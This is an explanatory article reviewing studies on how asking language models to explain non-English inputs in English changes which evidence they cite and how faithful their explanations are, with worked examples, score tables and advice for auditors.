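*Lost in Interpretation*, by Somnath Banerjee and colleagues, describes how a model can change the meaning of a Hindi message when summarising it in English. A customer writes that a payment through UPI, India's instant payment system, has left their account but has not arrived. The model sometimes writes that the transaction failed. An accurate summary would repeat what the customer reported and ask the team to check whether the payment is pending or needs reversing. If the team reads that the transaction failed, they might conclude that no money had moved and tell the customer to pay again.

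This mistake is in the English text, and the model may still have understood the Hindi and handled the complaint correctly. For an auditor who reads only English, the explanation may therefore lose details of the message, and it may separately misrepresent what the decision was based on.

### Three combinations of languages

Banerjee and colleagues tested whether the language of an explanation affects which evidence a model cites. They compared English texts explained in English, texts in another language explained in that language, and the same non-English texts explained in English. The other languages were Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali.

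The model had to choose a label, copy one to three passages from the text as evidence, and write a short explanation. The passages stayed in the original language even when the explanation was in English, so the researchers could hide them and run the model again.

The tasks were classifying sentence pairs (from the e-SNLI dataset), checking claims against Wikipedia (FEVER) and detecting hate speech (HateXplain). The models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are small by current standards, with roughly 7 and 8 billion parameters.

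All the non-English texts were machine translations. Two bilingual annotators per language checked 50 of them and found the meaning fully preserved in 86% (Bengali) to 92% (Chinese). The original label was no longer correct for 2% to 4%. The researchers removed the bad examples that the annotators found, but nobody checked the rest. Translation errors are unlikely to explain the results, because the model received the same translated texts whichever language it had to write its explanations in.

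Comprehensiveness here is how often hiding the quoted passages changes the label, and sufficiency is how often the passages alone keep it. Both use labels instead of probabilities. The researchers also measured how far the passages overlapped with human evidence. For e-SNLI this measure is rough, because people had written explanations instead of highlighting words. A program translated each explanation and treated any of its words that also appeared in the input as human evidence, which in one Hindi example included the word for "therefore".

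### Tidier evidence that matters less

The table gives Qwen's results on e-SNLI. In each cell, the first number is for explanations in the language of the input and the second is for explanations in English.

| Input | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Agreement with human evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.577, 0.507 | 0.341, 0.409 | 0.597, 0.516 |
| Hindi | 0.719, 0.461 | 0.253, 0.387 | 0.417, 0.467 |
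| Arabic | 0.659, 0.484 | 0.279, 0.402 | 0.500, 0.538 |
| Bengali | 0.488, 0.419 | 0.398, 0.451 | 0.375, 0.507 |

When Hindi texts were explained in English, hiding the evidence changed the label much less often, but the evidence alone was more often enough to produce the label. Banerjee and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards evidence that is a neat summary but that the model does not need for its decision.

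In one example, a woman takes an umbrella because it is raining, and Qwen must decide whether it follows that she used an umbrella because of the rain. When Qwen explained its answer in Hindi, it quoted the passages about both the rain and the umbrella, and hiding them changed the answer. In English it quoted only the passage about the rain, and hiding that did not change the answer. The English explanation reads well, but the passage about the umbrella, which it left out, probably mattered more to the answer.

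Comprehensiveness fell and sufficiency rose in all 24 combinations of task, language and model, and the fall in comprehensiveness was statistically significant in 19. The largest relative fall was for Qwen on Hindi fact-checking, from 0.579 to 0.101. Accuracy never changed by more than one percentage point, so the models were not simply doing worse at the tasks.

The wording of the prompt made little difference either. Across five versions, Qwen's comprehensiveness on the Hindi sentence pairs typically varied by about 0.03, compared with the fall of 0.258. Asking for the explanation before the evidence also changed little. The instruction to use English comes before anything the model writes, so it can affect the choice of evidence in either order.

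Agreement with human evidence was less consistent, rising in 16 of the 24 combinations. For Chinese, it fell with Qwen on e-SNLI and with both models on fact-checking, and in those cases the evidence also became less necessary.

### Other possible causes

The fall in comprehensiveness and the rise in sufficiency could have a single cause unrelated to the quoted evidence. Asking for an English explanation may make a model more likely to keep its label whatever the researchers hide. Fewer labels would then change when they hide the quoted evidence, and more would stay the same when they hide everything else. Hiding random passages of the same length would test this, but Banerjee and colleagues report no such control.

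The rise in sufficiency is also hard to interpret for e-SNLI. There are three possible labels, so a model guessing at random after the masking would match its original answer a third of the time. The Hindi figures, 0.253 and 0.387, are not far from this, so they are weak evidence that the quoted words alone had become better support for the answer.

It is also unclear whether the mismatch between languages is the cause. When the text and explanation were in the same language, Qwen's comprehensiveness on fact-checking was lowest for English, at 0.271. Explanations written in English may therefore contain evidence that is less necessary to the decision, even when the languages match. Asking for Hindi explanations of English texts would help separate the effect of writing in English from the effect of the mismatch, but the experiment did not include that combination.

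The paper's breakdown of individual e-SNLI examples also conflicts with its main results. The breakdown implies that Qwen's comprehensiveness fell in 63% of examples and rose in 19%. Each example scores either 0 or 1, so the average should have fallen by 0.44, but it fell by only 0.14 in the main results. The breakdown is therefore a poor guide to how common the pattern is.

The biggest limitation for free-text explanations is that all these measures cover the quoted passages, not the prose. Bilingual raters did judge how convincing the prose was, and their ratings correlated with the agreement scores at 0.67. But Banerjee and colleagues do not report whether the raters found the English explanations more convincing than the others, which would have been the most direct test of plausibility.

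### Hate speech

On hate speech, English explanations again came with less necessary evidence, but agreement with human evidence rose in four of the eight combinations of language and model and fell in the other four. For Bengali with Qwen, it fell from 0.359 to 0.280.

In one Chinese example, a post calls a group trash, uses a slur, and says they should get out of the city. When explaining in Chinese, Llama quoted the slur, and hiding the quoted passage changed the post's classification from hate speech to offensive. When explaining in English, Llama left out the slur and quoted the general hostility, and hiding that passage didn't change the classification.

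Banerjee and colleagues suggest that slang and culturally specific expressions get lost when the model explains in English. This is plausible, but their data is a weak test of it because the Chinese posts began as English posts and a program translated the insults. The Hindi and Telugu highlights in *X-MuTeST* would allow a better test.

### Larger models and other measures of faithfulness

Larger models also seem to treat reasoning in English differently from reasoning in other languages. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested models with up to 70 billion parameters on school mathematics problems in eleven languages. They made the models reason in the language of the question, then changed a number in the last sentence of the reasoning. One 32-billion-parameter model gave the wrong number as its answer 12% of the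 time in English and 40% to 61% in the other languages.

This suggests that the model's answers depended less on its written reasoning in English, which fits the low English score on fact-checking. However, a model may also ignore a planted error because it has redone the sum, which it can probably do better in English. The 70-billion-parameter model showed the opposite pattern, copying the wrong number less often in Chinese (7%) than in English (24%).

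*More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) studied whether models recognise that a mathematical problem has no solution. Gemma and Qwen models were more faithful in French and Greek than in English, but Llama-3.1-8B was most faithful in English. In *Lost in Interpretation*, the same Llama model cited less necessary evidence whenever it explained in English, so the effect of language may depend on the task as well as the model.

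*A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) used better human evidence, because native speakers highlighted words directly in Danish and Italian versions of film reviews. Agreement between the models and these annotators was mostly moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.4 to 0.6, but only about 0.3 for Mistral in both languages and for Gemma in Danish. Low agreement can therefore occur without any mismatch between languages.

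None of these three studies had models explain a text in a language other than the one it was written in, so they can't confirm the main finding. They do show that results from English don't necessarily hold in other languages.

### Details lost in English

The bank's problem was a lost detail, and two studies measured how often such losses affect answers. In *Translating the Translator*, Agrawal, Feng and Leung (2026) had one copy of an 8-billion-parameter model extract facts from a passage and another copy answer a question using only those facts. The facts either stayed in the passage's language or were put into English, and with English the model also had to translate the answer back. The passages were professional human translations.

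The share of answers that matched the reference exactly fell from 44% to 14% for Hindi and from 55% to 42% for Spanish when the facts went through English. These falls overstate what an English-speaking auditor would lose, because some information may be lost in going from English back to the original language, and because an answer in slightly different words counts as wrong. For Chinese, for example, exact matches fell by 28 percentage points, but a score that gives credit for partial matches fell by 18.

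Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, found that models usually answered more accurately when they reasoned in English than in the language of the question, especially on expert science questions. Translation mistakes still caused many of the errors models made when reasoning in English. On school mathematics, a model judge attributed 77% of one model's wrong answers to translation for languages with little training data, and 30% for well-resourced languages. On the science questions, the share was between 33% and 44%.

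A model may need to reason in English to handle a medical question well, but lose a detail of the patient's own account by doing so.

### Ratings by doctors and native speakers

The closest medical study is *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models*, by Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues (2026). Physicians wrote 180 short patient cases in French and translated them into English. Two physicians scored five models' diagnoses and reasoning out of 18.

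Four models scored 0.37 to 0.91 points higher in English than in French. The gap was mostly in the reasoning. Llama-3.1-405B, for instance, got full marks for considering alternative diagnoses in 82% of ratings in English and 68% in French. OpenAI's o3 showed no overall difference, but its median score was a perfect 18 in both languages, which left little room for a difference to show.

This is good evidence that language can affect the quality of medical explanations, even in a model with 405 billion parameters. But the languages of the case and the explanation changed together, and the physicians did not test faithfulness. The relevant comparison for an auditor would be a French case explained in English. Law has a similar gap, since Nair and Anish worked only in English.

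Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025), in *mR3*, came closer to isolating the language of the explanation. Native speakers of 12 languages rated the reasons that a large open model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave for its judgements of other models' responses. On a scale from 1 to 3, these were the averages:

| How the model produced the reasons | Factual correctness | Logical coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Written in English | 2.97 | 2.81 |
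| Written in the language of the input | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Written in English, then translated | 2.78 | 2.64 |

The differences are small, partly because the researchers kept only examples on which the model reached the right judgement in both languages. Several raters preferred reasons in their own language even though those reasons scored slightly lower. Training raised the factual correctness score of a 14-billion-parameter model's reasons in the input language from 2.06 to 2.78.

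### Choosing a language for the explanation

Banerjee and colleagues recommend auditing explanations in the language of the input and treating English versions as summaries. Their evidence for a loss of faithfulness is incomplete, but the advice is sensible because anyone who could read the complaint would easily see the bank's error.

If the auditor needs English, the bank could have the model explain in Hindi and then translate the explanation. The translation may lose details, but it can't change which evidence the model has already chosen. Keeping the quoted Hindi beside the English would also let a Hindi speaker check a sample. None of these studies compared this method with asking for English directly, but doing so would need only the existing data and a translation step.

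Making the model reason entirely in Hindi is a more drastic change, and its effect on accuracy is hard to predict. Zhao and colleagues found that forcing models to reason in Yoruba lowered their accuracy, but forcing the 70-billion-parameter model to reason in Hindi raised its general-knowledge accuracy from 65% to 75%.

In medicine, the language of the explanation might also affect which country's rules the model cites. Suppose a model rules out metoclopramide in a Chinese exam question and is then asked why in English. It might draw on American prescribing information, which lacks the Chinese rule, and give a reason that had nothing to do with its answer.

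An auditor can also test the decision without relying on the explanation's language. Changing the Hindi complaint to say that the money has arrived should change how the model handles it. A Hindi speaker should make the edit, because if a model writes it and it has no effect, the edit itself may be faulty. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) tested model-written edits in six languages and found that the English ones generally changed the prediction more often.
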